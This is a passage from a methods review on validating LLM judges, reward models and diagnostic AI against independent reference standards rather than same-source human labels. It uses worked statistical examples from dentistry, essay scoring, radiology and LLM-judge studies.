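| Dentist 3 | 0.81 | about 0.61 | 40% | 26% |
| Dentists' consensus | 0.77 | 0.67 | 44% | 33% |
| Micro-CT | 0.67 | 0.67 | 29% | 29% |

The highest AUC was 0.81 against matching labels and 0.67 against micro-CT, but these figures came from different models. Between matching labels and micro-CT, the AUC fell by 0.10 for the consensus model and by about 0.20 for the model trained on Dentist 3's labels. That model had looked like the best of the seven, but against micro-CT it was no better than most of the others.

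Two things probably inflated the scores against matching labels. The dentists and the models saw the same radiographs, so both could miss decay that the images showed poorly. Each model had also learned the habits of particular labellers, and repeating them raised its score. The same two things could inflate reward models' scores.

Training on better labels, from micro-CT, did not make the model more accurate than the consensus model. For the earliest stage of decay, all seven models had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.56, perhaps because the radiographs contain too little information about such small lesions. Researchers can use an independent standard to find out that an evaluator is missing something, but the evaluator's input will still lack that information.

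The standard was also imperfect, because only one dentist labelled the scans and the researchers could not transfer the outlines exactly to the flat radiographs. These flaws may explain some of the fall in scores.

### Independence, accuracy and construct validity

Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish three easily confused properties of a reference. The table adds an example for an LLM judge that reviews computer programs.

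| Property | Question | In dentistry | For an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Does the reference use information that the evaluator lacks? | CBCT, when the AI sees only a radiograph | Running the program, when the judge only reads it |
| Accuracy | How often is the reference right? | CBCT finds about 89% of cases confirmed in tissue | The tests catch most bugs |
| Construct validity | Does the reference measure what the evaluator is supposed to detect? | A dark patch may not be apical periodontitis | A program that passes may still be hard to maintain |

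A reference can be independent without being accurate. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a study that compared chest CT scans with a laboratory test for COVID-19 and found that the scans had a sensitivity of 97 percent but a specificity of only 25 percent. The laboratory test can miss early infections, so some of the patients counted as false positives may have been infected.

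Accuracy does not guarantee construct validity either. CBCT shows a dark patch in the bone more reliably than a radiograph does, but it doesn't establish the cause. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a series of 1,611 lesions around tooth roots in which 5.6 percent did not come from infection inside the tooth. In another series of 236 reports on tissue removed in surgery, the figure was 42.4 percent. The second group contained patients selected for surgery, so neither percentage applies to patients in general. Some of these lesions were cysts or tumours, for which a root canal may be the wrong treatment.

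Human labels made from the same information the AI sees can be adequate when the claim is modest. If a developer claims only that an AI marks the dark patches that experts would mark on a radiograph, the experts' readings are the right reference. But the developer would be overclaiming if they described that agreement as detecting disease. Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend calling it "concordance with the expert reading" instead, a term that would also suit many validation studies of LLM judges.

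Reporting guidelines don't require researchers to make this distinction. Alkhattab and Bokhary looked at five sets of guidelines for diagnostic and AI studies. Under all five, researchers are asked to describe the reference and the people who provided it, but not to state whether the reference was independent of the test. A study can therefore follow all five while reporting only how well two readers of the same image agree.

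### An evaluator that votes on its own standard

Pavlou and colleagues give an example of incorporation bias from a study of scans for detecting blocked or faulty shunts, which drain fluid from around the brain. The reference was the surgeons' decision to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. A scan that persuaded them to operate would automatically count as correct. Incorporation bias makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

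An AI's own judgement can also enter the standard through a vote. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticise a study that compared a commercial AI system with 11 radiologists on 50 sets of X-rays of cats and dogs. The study used the median opinion of the observers, including the AI, as the correct answer for each finding.

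Suppose four radiologists and an AI vote on 100 findings, with the majority vote as the standard, and the radiologists split evenly on ten. The AI's vote decides those ten, so it is right on all of them by definition. If it had been guessing on them, it would have matched an independent standard on about five. Including its vote in the standard would then add about five percentage points to its measured accuracy, all from the hardest findings.

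The study also classified findings as ambiguous or clear by how much the observers disagreed, again counting the AI as one of them. If the AI misread a simple X-ray, its own mistake could make the finding look ambiguous. Joslyn and colleagues therefore doubt the reported result that the AI did better than the median radiologist on difficult cases. They add that 84 percent of the findings were normal, so a system that called everything normal would have been right 84 percent of the time.

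Leaving the evaluator out of the vote would remedy this, but errors that come from a shared image would remain. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no sign that an AI's output had influenced the labels in any of their 44 studies, but most of the studies were still exposed to shared errors.

The same rule applies when researchers use a panel of LLM judges to create reference labels. The panel should not include any judge that they will use the labels to evaluate, and including a closely related model may cause some of the same inflation.

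### Essay scores and writing outside the test

The question of independent standards arose in automated essay scoring long before LLM judges. Researchers usually validated these systems by comparing their scores with those of human readers of the same essays. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, cite cases where the correlation was 0.94 or higher, and a study in which essay length accounted for 85 percent of the variation in one system's scores. Length is also among the strongest predictors of human scores, so the systems could achieve some of this agreement by counting words.

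Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, looked for evidence outside the test. They studied e-rater, a system that predicts human scores from measurable features of an essay, such as sentence structure, linking phrases and topic-related vocabulary. About 900 prospective graduate students wrote two test essays each, and also submitted writing from their university courses and reported their grades.

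E-rater's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the human scores for the same essays. The correlations with outside evidence were much lower:

| Outside evidence | Two human readers per essay | One human reader per essay | e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, graded by trained essay readers | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Students' comparison of themselves with their peers | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
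| The same coursework, graded by professors | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The low correlations do not prove that the test scores were poor. Students write coursework on different subjects, with more time and perhaps with help. The coursework grades were also unreliable, with a reliability of 0.57 for the two samples together. Correcting for this raises e-rater's correlation from 0.24 to about 0.32 and the human readers' from 0.38 to about 0.50.

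The difference between e-rater and the human readers is more informative, because both were compared with the same imperfect standard. E-rater did worse on every measure in the table, although the gap was small for course grades. If its scores were just the human scores plus noise, their expected correlation with the coursework would be 0.74 × 0.38, or 0.28. The observed correlation was 0.24, and chance could explain the difference. But scores of that kind would also reproduce any irrelevant preferences the human readers had. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that such shared preferences might partly explain the agreement between human and automated scores.

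The coursework grades were not fully independent either. Trained essay readers graded the coursework, and they may have had the same tastes as the readers who scored the test. This could help explain why the human scores correlated at 0.38 with those readers' grades but only 0.16 with the professors' grades for the same work. Another explanation is that professors in different courses used different standards, which would make their grades noisier.

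Sara Weigle did a similar study in 2010 with the TOEFL iBT, an English test for non-native speakers. She compared e-rater's scores with outside evidence, including students' self-assessments, their instructors' assessments and independent ratings of writing from outside the test. Barkaoui and Woodworth describe the correlations as high, but Weigle calls them moderate in her abstract. Either description is consistent with e-rater measuring some real writing ability, but moderate correlations give less support for using its scores in place of broader evidence about a student's writing.

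### LLM judges on questions with known answers

For LLM judges, an answer key can provide an independent standard if the judge doesn't see it, as on JudgeBench. A judge is likely to have particular trouble when it doesn't know the answer itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) studied this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* using MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. They replaced the answer key with one model's answers and ranked other models by how well they matched. When they used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was right 79 percent of the time, the ranking of the ten leading models of July 2024 was badly distorted.

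An accurate judge can still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks a model's answer as correct if it matches the judge's own. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks the models' right answers as wrong and their wrong answers as right. It therefore gives Model A 95 and Model B 85, though their true scores are 85 and 95.

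| | Truly correct | Marked correct by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

The judge marks a model down on every question that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge answers correctly, the judge ranks the models in the reverse of their true order. Real models rarely fit this pattern exactly, so the judge's ranking of the ten leading models was distorted but not reversed.

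Human labels would not expose the problem if the labellers had the same gaps in their knowledge as the judge. If a labeller gave the same 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the validation study would show perfect agreement. Giving both the labeller and the judge a correct answer key would fix this.

A judge that agrees closely with a correct key can still be biased. Suppose a judge grades 90 percent of each model's answers correctly. If all its mistakes are wrong answers that it accepts, a model with a true score of 80 percent will appear to score 90. If all its mistakes with another model are right answers that it rejects, a true score of 85 percent will appear as 75. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, without further assumptions, agreement would have to exceed 99 percent for every model to guarantee the right order when scores differ by only a few points. That figure is for the worst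 case, and a judge that makes similar mistakes with every model can rank them correctly with much lower agreement.

### How many items need the independent standard

An independent standard is often expensive, so researchers may apply it to a small sample and use the judge for the rest. Dorner and colleagues show that if each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of independently checked answers needed by more than half. Under these conditions, an estimate from 500 checked answers and any number of judge verdicts can be at most as precise as one from 1,000 checked answers alone.

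The limit applies especially to the newest models, because they may be better than any available judge. It can be looser when judging an answer is much easier than producing one. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, larger savings appeared only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

Checking mainly the answers that the judge flags as faulty distorts the validation results. Researchers may be tempted to do this because those answers seem most likely to contain errors. Pavlou and colleagues call the distortion partial verification bias.

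Suppose a set contains 100 faulty answers and 100 good ones, and a judge flags 60 of the faulty answers and 10 of the good ones. Experts check all 70 flagged answers but only a random tenth of the 130 unflagged ones, and that sample contains four faulty answers and nine good ones.

| | True figure | Calculated from checked answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty answers that the judge flags | 60% | 60 of 64, or 94% |
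| Share of good answers that the judge passes | 90% | 9 of 19, or 47% |

Both figures are badly wrong, even though the experts made no mistakes. Because the experts checked a random tenth of the unflagged answers, the researchers can recover the true figures in this example by counting each of those answers ten times. In practice, an estimate based on four faulty answers would be very uncertain, so it would be better to check more of the unflagged answers. Simple weighting would not work if the experts had chosen unflagged answers that looked suspicious.

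### What an automatic standard leaves out

A standard based on new information can still be deficient, omitting part of the target quality. An answer key for a multiple-choice question shows whether the final choice is right, but a model can reach the right choice by guessing or faulty reasoning. Software tests check whether a program gives the expected results, but its maintainers may still reject it because it is insecure, duplicates existing code or is hard to change.

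Suppose AI systems propose 100 changes to a piece of software. Sixty pass the tests, and the maintainers would accept only 40, all of which pass. One judge predicts the test results perfectly, and another predicts the maintainers' decisions perfectly.

| | Agreement with the tests | Agreement with the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that predicts the tests | 100% | 80% |
| Judge that predicts the maintainers | 80% | 100% |

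Tests may be a suitable standard if the target is code that produces the right results, but using them as the standard favours the wrong judge when the target is code that the maintainers can use. Tests can also be too strict. For example, a correct program may fail because it formats its output in an unexpected way.

An independent standard can miss part of what it is meant to measure, which complicates comparing it with same-source labels. When an AI judge agrees more with human readers than with test results, the judge and the readers may share errors, or they may both have detected a real problem that the tests don't cover.

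To tell these explanations apart, researchers can sample programs on which the judge and the human labelers agree with each other but not with the tests, and ask a maintainer to try out the code and examine it in detail. If the judge and the labelers rejected a program that passed the tests, and the maintainer finds a security flaw in it, the tests were inadequate. If they accepted a program that failed the tests, and the maintainer confirms that it crashes on ordinary input, they made the same mistake.

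## Experiments that change what raters know or what the item shows

Many AI outputs, such as legal memos or dietary advice, cannot be checked against an answer key or by running a program, and asking an expert to investigate every item would cost too much. Researchers can still find out why an AI judge and human raters agree by changing one part of the validation study and measuring agreement again. They can give the raters more information, edit a single cue in an item, or choose items that look better or worse than they are.

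### Giving raters different information

In the simplest version, researchers randomly assign similar raters to groups that label the same answers. One group sees only the answer. Another also sees the explanation that came with it, and a third gets sources, tools and time to check. The researchers then compare how closely the judge agrees with each group.

Giving raters better information can distinguish the two worlds of the correlation model. The judge follows quality and length in World A but only quality in World B, and in both worlds it correlates at 0.66 with people who just read the answers. Suppose people who can check the answers ignore length and respond to quality with a strength of 0.90. The judge's correlation with them falls from 0.66 to 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 in World A and rises to 0.845 × 0.90 = 0.76 in World B.

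Spearman's correction also works for these labels. Two informed raters would correlate at 0.81, so the corrected value is 0.54 / √0.81 = 0.60, which is the true validity of World A's judge. With the uninformed labels, the same correction gave 0.845.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) found a pattern like World A's. LLM judges and people compared pairs of answers to 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. The judge agreed with lay users 80 percent of the time, but with dietitians only 68 percent and with clinical psychologists 64 percent. The judge and the lay users may have liked the same superficial features. But experts differ from lay people in more than information, and they may also want different things from an answer or disagree more among themselves, which would limit how closely any judge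 could match them.

The study was also small, with ten experts per field, each paid $75. If each answer gets one label, researchers need about 200 answers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 80 to 68 percent.

### Answers with and without a justification

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, varied the information given to both people and LLMs. They took 40 competition maths problems that an AI model had answered, half of them correctly. Nineteen students judged whether the answers were right, seeing the model's working for eight problems and only its final answer for another eight. Three small LLMs judged all 40, either immediately or after reasoning.

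Because the correct answers were known, we can calculate how much people and LLMs would be expected to agree if their errors were independent. When two raters each pass about half the answers, and each is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones, the expected kappa is (2a − 1)(2h − 1), where a and h are their accuracies.

| What raters saw, and how the LLMs judged | LLM accuracy | Student accuracy | Kappa | Kappa expected from independent errors |
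|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, immediately | 55% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Answer only, after reasoning | 85% | 84% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Answer and working, immediately | 85% | 81% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Answer and working, after reasoning | 91% | 81% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Kappa rises from 0.07 in the first row to 0.50 in the third, mostly because of the LLMs' higher accuracy. Agreement is noticeably above the expected level only in the third row, and that gap of 0.07 could easily be chance with 40 problems and about 150 student verdicts per condition. The experiment therefore gives little sign that persuasive working misled students and LLMs together.

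The rise to 85 percent in the first row exaggerates how much the working would help on a random sample of problems. Zhu and colleagues chose the problems partly by whether LLMs had judged the bare answers correctly, taking equal numbers of successes and failures. This alone would keep accuracy on the bare answers near 50 percent.

A model's own explanation may not make raters better informed. In a larger experiment, Zhu and colleagues showed LLM raters the working behind wrong answers they had missed when they saw only the answer. In primary-school maths, the raters caught 72 percent of these errors when the working came from Tulu 3.1 8B, but only 60 percent after developers had trained that model further on preferences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the faulty working more convincing.

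Fact-checking helped raters more than clearer writing did. When a stronger model marked doubtful claims in another model's explanations, raters caught 51 percent of such errors on MMLU, up from 29 percent. An informed group of raters therefore needs evidence from outside the answer.

Even then, people may miss the errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey, cites a study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries despite unlimited time. If an informed group misses the same errors as everyone else, the judge's agreement with it will not fall, and researchers may wrongly conclude that there was no shared cue. Including a few answers with known errors would show whether the extra information helped.

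### Information that only changes expectations

Some information influences raters but reveals nothing about the output. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms. An introductory page either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same family.

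Before using the model, people who expected too much rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people who expected too little rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed during the session but did not close. How much people's impressions changed depended on whether the model had met their expectations, and was not clearly related to the quality of their work.

GPT-5 scored that work, and its scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the model's real strength. The description's effect was smaller, at 0.14, and not statistically significant. Morabito and colleagues conclude that expectations changed people's opinions but not their results. But the 95 percent interval for the description's effect runs from about −0.11 to 0.39, so a moderate effect on results remains possible. The scores were also noisy. GPT-5's correlation with human raters was only 0.30, the same as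 the human raters' correlation with each other.

Participants rated the model as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show how much its name would change the label for a single answer. The experiment does give researchers a reason to withhold the name from every group. If the informed group learns which model wrote each answer, a change in its labels could come from the model's reputation instead of the evidence. Morabito and colleagues leave open whether a model's name also influences LLM judges. Researchers could test this by showing a true or false model name to people and to the judge separately.

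Morabito and colleagues had 54 people per condition and paid them $12.50 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for the best entry in each task. They based the sample size on an 18-person pilot, which they acknowledge gave only a rough estimate of the effects.

### Editing one cue

Researchers can also keep the raters' information the same and change the answer. They make two versions that differ only in one cue, such as length or list formatting, and have different people score each version. The judge scores both versions in separate calls. If the cue is unrelated to quality, its contribution to the judge–human correlation is approximately

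contribution = q(1 − q) × ΔJ × ΔH / (σ_J × σ_H)

ΔJ and ΔH are the average changes in the judge's and people's scores when the cue is present. In the original validation sample, q is the share of answers with the cue, and σ_J and σ_H are the standard deviations of the judge's and people's scores. The result is bd from the correlation model, expressed in quantities researchers can measure.

For example, suppose half the answers in a sample contain lists, and adding a list raises the judge's score by 0.6 points and people's scores by 0.4. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, lists contribute 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06 to the correlation.

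The average changes in the judge's and people's scores can both be zero even when the judge and people respond alike. Flattery, for example, might raise both scores for some answers and lower both for others. To detect this, researchers can multiply the two changes for each answer and average the products. Random errors don't bias that average as long as the judge's and people's errors are unrelated. Researchers also can't simply add up the contributions of cues that often occur together, such as lists and headings.

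### Why imperfect edits mislead

Researchers usually have an LLM edit the answers, and it may change more than they asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the first letter affected a reward model's scores. The true effect should have been about zero.

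Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite one review so that it no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly attribute a two-point loss to the initial vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives the correct estimate of the vowel's effect, which is zero.

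This double rewriting assumes that unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score does not depend on the cue. The first assumption could easily fail when the cue is length, because an LLM may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove facts when it shortens one. The second rewrite would not cancel that difference. There is also no objective test of whether an edit changed anything else, so researchers have to read a sample of the rewrites.

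The method is cheap for reward models. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 reviews twice. They found that length had a much smaller effect on several leading reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested.

Human scores cost more. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used double rewriting in their experiments on lists, flattery and other cues, paid $1 per judgement for most cues, so three judgements on each of 100 pairs cost about $300. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a preference rate near 50 percent is about 10 percentage points. Their instructions asked raters to pay close attention to both content and formatting, which may have made them notice lists more than they would in an ordinary study.

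*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow an individual user's preferences, compared six models' accuracy on original and paraphrased answers. No model's accuracy changed by more than about two percentage points. This suggests that the models didn't depend on particular phrases, but they may still have preferred answers of a certain length or layout, since a paraphrase can leave both unchanged.

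### Changing both at once

An experiment that both varies people's information and edits a cue reveals more than either change alone. The figures below are invented judge–human correlations for World A, assuming as before that informed people ignore length.

| Invented figures | Length varies | Length made equal |
|---|---|---|
| People who only read the answer | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| People with sources and time to check | 0.54 | 0.68 |

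Making the answers equally long has opposite effects in the two rows:

- For people who only read the answer, the correlation falls by 0.14, because they and the judge can no longer agree about length.
- For people who check the answer, it rises by 0.14. They ignored length all along, so the judge's preference for it only added noise.

Giving people information lowers the correlation by 0.12 when length varies, because it removes the shared preference, but raises it by 0.16 when length is equal, because informed people follow quality more closely. In World B, the correlations would be 0.66 in the top row and 0.76 in the bottom row, whether or not length varied.

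The 0.14 drop in correlation in the top row understates the contribution of length, which is 0.30 in World A. Removing length reduces the total variation in the scores, so quality accounts for a larger share of what remains. Researchers who want the contribution itself can calculate it with the formula for edited cues instead.

An experiment like this needs about 340 answers per cell, or 1,360 labels in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.66 to 0.52. If a quick label costs $1 and a carefully checked one costs $40, the total is about $28,000. Using the same answers in every cell would reduce the number needed, but each person should see only one version of an answer. Zhu and colleagues likewise never showed a student the same problem twice.

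### Choosing items where appearance and quality conflict

In most samples, better answers also look better, so judges that rely on appearance and judges that recognise quality make the same choices. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared them in pairs. The document written to the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of comparisons, and the lawyers chose it 66.9 percent of the time. A judge that always chose the longer document would agree with the lawyers on about 67 percent of these pairs, and so would a judge that always recognised the document written to the higher level.

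Yang and colleagues then made length and intended quality conflict. For 300 comparisons, they generated a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers judged the new pairs. They chose the better document 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent. On these pairs, the judge that counts words would agree with the lawyers 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the judge that recognises intended quality.

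Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length by assuming that it helped the better document before the change and hurt it equally afterwards. On that assumption, length explains the whole fall, because its effect went from a gain of 13.3 points to an equal loss. That gain is about two-thirds of the lawyers' original 20.3-point lead over chance. The estimate is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the share of the lead that length does not explain runs from roughly 6 to 57 percent. It also doesn't isolate bias, because some of the longer documents may have contained more useful analysis.

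Lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison in the original study, so 300 comparisons would take about 10 hours. Yang and colleagues value lawyers' time at $125 and $1,000 an hour, so that time would be worth $1,200 to $9,600.

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, varies correctness and style separately. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports that it has about 1,330 prompts, each with three correct and three incorrect responses. Each set of three contains a short answer, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with formatting. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in three of these, the incorrect response does in another three, and the styles match in the rest.

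In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used RM-Bench to test a reward model before and after reweighting each example in its training data to reduce the model's reliance on style.

| Comparison | Original accuracy | Accuracy after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is more elaborate | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Styles match | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Incorrect answer is more elaborate | 42.4% | 56.6% |
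| Average | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The average hardly changed, but the gap between the first and third rows shrank from 45 points to 17. Without the separate rows, the two models would have looked equally good for the same reasons.

Researchers who don't know the quality of every item in a sample can check a few hundred items against an independent standard, pick out those where appearance and quality conflict, and collect extra human and judge labels for them. If people and the judge both prefer the polished wrong answer, they are probably relying on the same cue. If both prefer the plain correct one, their agreement reflects quality.

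Results from such a sample don't describe the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose appearance and quality conflict in 100 of 1,000 pairs, and researchers test all 100 of those and 100 ordinary pairs. The judge is right on 90 percent of the ordinary pairs and 40 percent of the conflicting ones, so its accuracy in the sample is 65 percent. Weighting the two groups by how common they are gives an overall accuracy of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40, or 85 percent. The judge's rate of agreement with people needs the same adjustment.

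The weights can also change which model scores higher. If the correct answer were more elaborate in 60 percent of real comparisons and less elaborate in 10 percent, Wang and colleagues' original model would be right 78 percent of the time and the reweighted one 71 percent. The original model would do better because it relies more on style, which would be a useful hint.

Conflicts that researchers construct may be easier to judge than natural ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025), another benchmark, includes wrong answers from models told to make subtle factual errors, and others with ordinary mistakes. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were natural. Its developers used GPT-4o to sort answers by accuracy and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check the result, and discarded around 30 percent of the items because the two models disagreed. This filter removes many doubtful labels, but it keeps an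 item when both models make the same mistake.

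## Statistical methods for separating shared cues from validity

The experiments in the previous section need new labels. Statistical methods can help separate shared cues from validity in an ordinary validation study if researchers add a few measurements, such as each answer's length, ratings of a second quality, or outside evidence of whether the answer was right. Each method depends on an assumption that researchers can't confirm from the judge's and people's scores.

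### The lens model equation

Psychologists use the lens model to study how people judge something they can't observe directly. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe an example from 1955 in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots. These features are the cues, or the "lens" through which the psychologist views the patient's intelligence. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' IQ test scores was 0.47. Researchers use one regression to predict the IQ scores from the cues and another to predict the psychologist's estimates from the same cues, then compare the two sets of predictions.

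To study an AI judge, researchers can put the human label in the IQ score's place and use measurable features of the text as cues, such as word count and number of headings. An equation that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 then divides the judge–human correlation into two parts:

r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√((1 − R₁²)(1 − R₂²))

- R₁ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the best prediction of them from the cues. R₂ is the same for the human.
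- G is the correlation between the two predictions. It is high when the judge and the human give the cues similar relative weights.
- C is the correlation between what remains of the two scores after subtracting the predictions.

Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.66 with a human's. Predictions from surface cues correlate at 0.6 with the judge's scores and 0.5 with the human's, and G, the correlation between the two sets of predictions, is 0.9. The cues then contribute 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, so about 41 percent of the agreement comes from them. The other 0.39 is C × √(0.64 × 0.75), so C, the correlation between the residuals, is about 0.56.

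The 0.27 is spurious and the 0.39 genuine only if the measured cues have nothing to do with quality and no other irrelevant cue influences both raters. The second condition is hard to meet. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens model results from 259 task settings and found an average correlation of 0.55 between judgements and outcomes, with an average G of 0.81. The average C was 0.05, but this assumes that C was zero for many experiments that didn't report it. When people had to find or assess the cues themselves, as readers of a text do, C averaged 0.13, compared with 0.03 when the experimenters supplied the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that people were using information the researchers had not measured. A C of 0.56 between a judge and a human could likewise come from quality, from unmeasured cues such as a confident tone, or from both.

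These averages are also a poor comparison for AI judges because Karelaia and Hogarth left out the most similar studies, those in which the criterion was another person's judgement.

Measuring more cues helps only if the sample is large. With 100 answers, twenty features unrelated to either score would appear to explain about 0.13 of a 0.66 correlation between the scores, because regression fits some of the chance variation in both. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the regressions on some of the answers and applying them to the rest.

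The police experiment on assessment centres used a lens model to compare assessors with supervisors, and researchers have begun to apply the model to LLMs. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) had ten LLMs decide 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial. They estimated how much weight the court and each LLM gave to 45 yes-or-no features of a case, then compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical proportions and negative for opposing ones. The similarity ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini. This measure resembles G, but the study has no counterpart to C, so it doesn't show how far the court and an LLM agree for reasons other than these weights.

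Their second study shows why a close match isn't always desirable. In a set of historical credit decisions, the lender gave about as much weight to applicants' sex and marital status as to their housing or employment record. An LLM that weighted these factors the same way would agree with the lender partly by repeating what may have been discrimination.

Researchers can also look for cues inside an LLM judge. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, separates the cues a model encodes from how it uses them to answer. He asked six open-weight models, before and after the training that makes them assistants, whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in reverse. An LLM judge can therefore fail to use a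 valid cue that it has encoded.

Training labels can reverse how a judge uses a cue. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data, its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became reversed on chat messages. A judge trained on good labels for one kind of text may therefore need separate validation on another.

### Partial correlation

C is a partial correlation, meaning the correlation between two scores after removing what other variables predict in each. For a single cue S, such as length, the formula is

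partial r = (r_JH − r_JS·r_HS) / √((1 − r_JS²)(1 − r_HS²))

where r_JH is the judge–human correlation, and r_JS and r_HS are the correlations of the judge's and the human's scores with the cue.

In World A of the correlation model, where the judge and the human respond to both quality and length, the partial correlation between their scores, controlling for length, is (0.66 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.69, or 0.52. In World B, where they respond only to quality, length correlates with neither score, so the partial correlation stays at 0.66. Partial correlation distinguishes the two worlds here because length and quality are unrelated.

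If better answers also tend to be longer, controlling for length removes real validity. Suppose the raters in World B still pay no attention to length, but length and quality correlate at 0.6. Length now correlates at 0.51 with the judge's scores and 0.47 with the human's, only because both sets of scores follow quality. The partial correlation falls to 0.55, almost as low as in World A, although none of the agreement is spurious. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only if they know how strongly length predicts quality, which requires a measure of quality.

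Measuring the cue imperfectly causes the opposite error. Suppose the cue in World A is how thorough an answer looks, and word count correlates with it at 0.7. Controlling for word count lowers the correlation from 0.66 to 0.60, whereas controlling for the cue itself would lower it to 0.52, so most of the cue's effect remains.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and a panel of three LLM judges rate the behaviour of 25 models, including how responsive each was to users. The people's and judges' average responsiveness ratings correlated at 0.59, and at 0.58 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

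This is some evidence that those three cues aren't the source of the agreement, but it doesn't rule out cues that are harder to count, such as warmth or confidence. The original correlation is also very uncertain because it comes from only 25 models. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.06 to 0.86.

Controlling for length would be a mistake when length is part of the quality being rated, as it is for verbosity in the same data. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, while people's correlated at 0.44. The judges' and people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.53. Controlling for word count with the formula lowers this to about 0.33, but much of the agreement removed would be genuine. The judges may still rely on word count too heavily, since people seem to mean more by verbosity than the number of words.

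### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Another approach is to have the judge and people rate two qualities of each answer, such as accuracy and clarity. If they agree because both give long answers higher scores, the judge's accuracy score may also predict a person's clarity score.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a paper on psychological tests, Campbell and Fiske (1959) define reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between "maximally different methods". Most pairs of methods fall in between. By these definitions, agreement between an LLM judge and a person who reads the same text with the same rubric is closer to reliability than researchers usually assume.

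They recommend measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix. A valid measure should meet four conditions:

1. Scores for the same trait from different methods correlate substantially.
2. These correlations are higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They are also higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
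4. The traits show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods the researchers use.

Many tests failed. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyse, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children's ratings seem to have reflected a general opinion of each classmate more than either trait.

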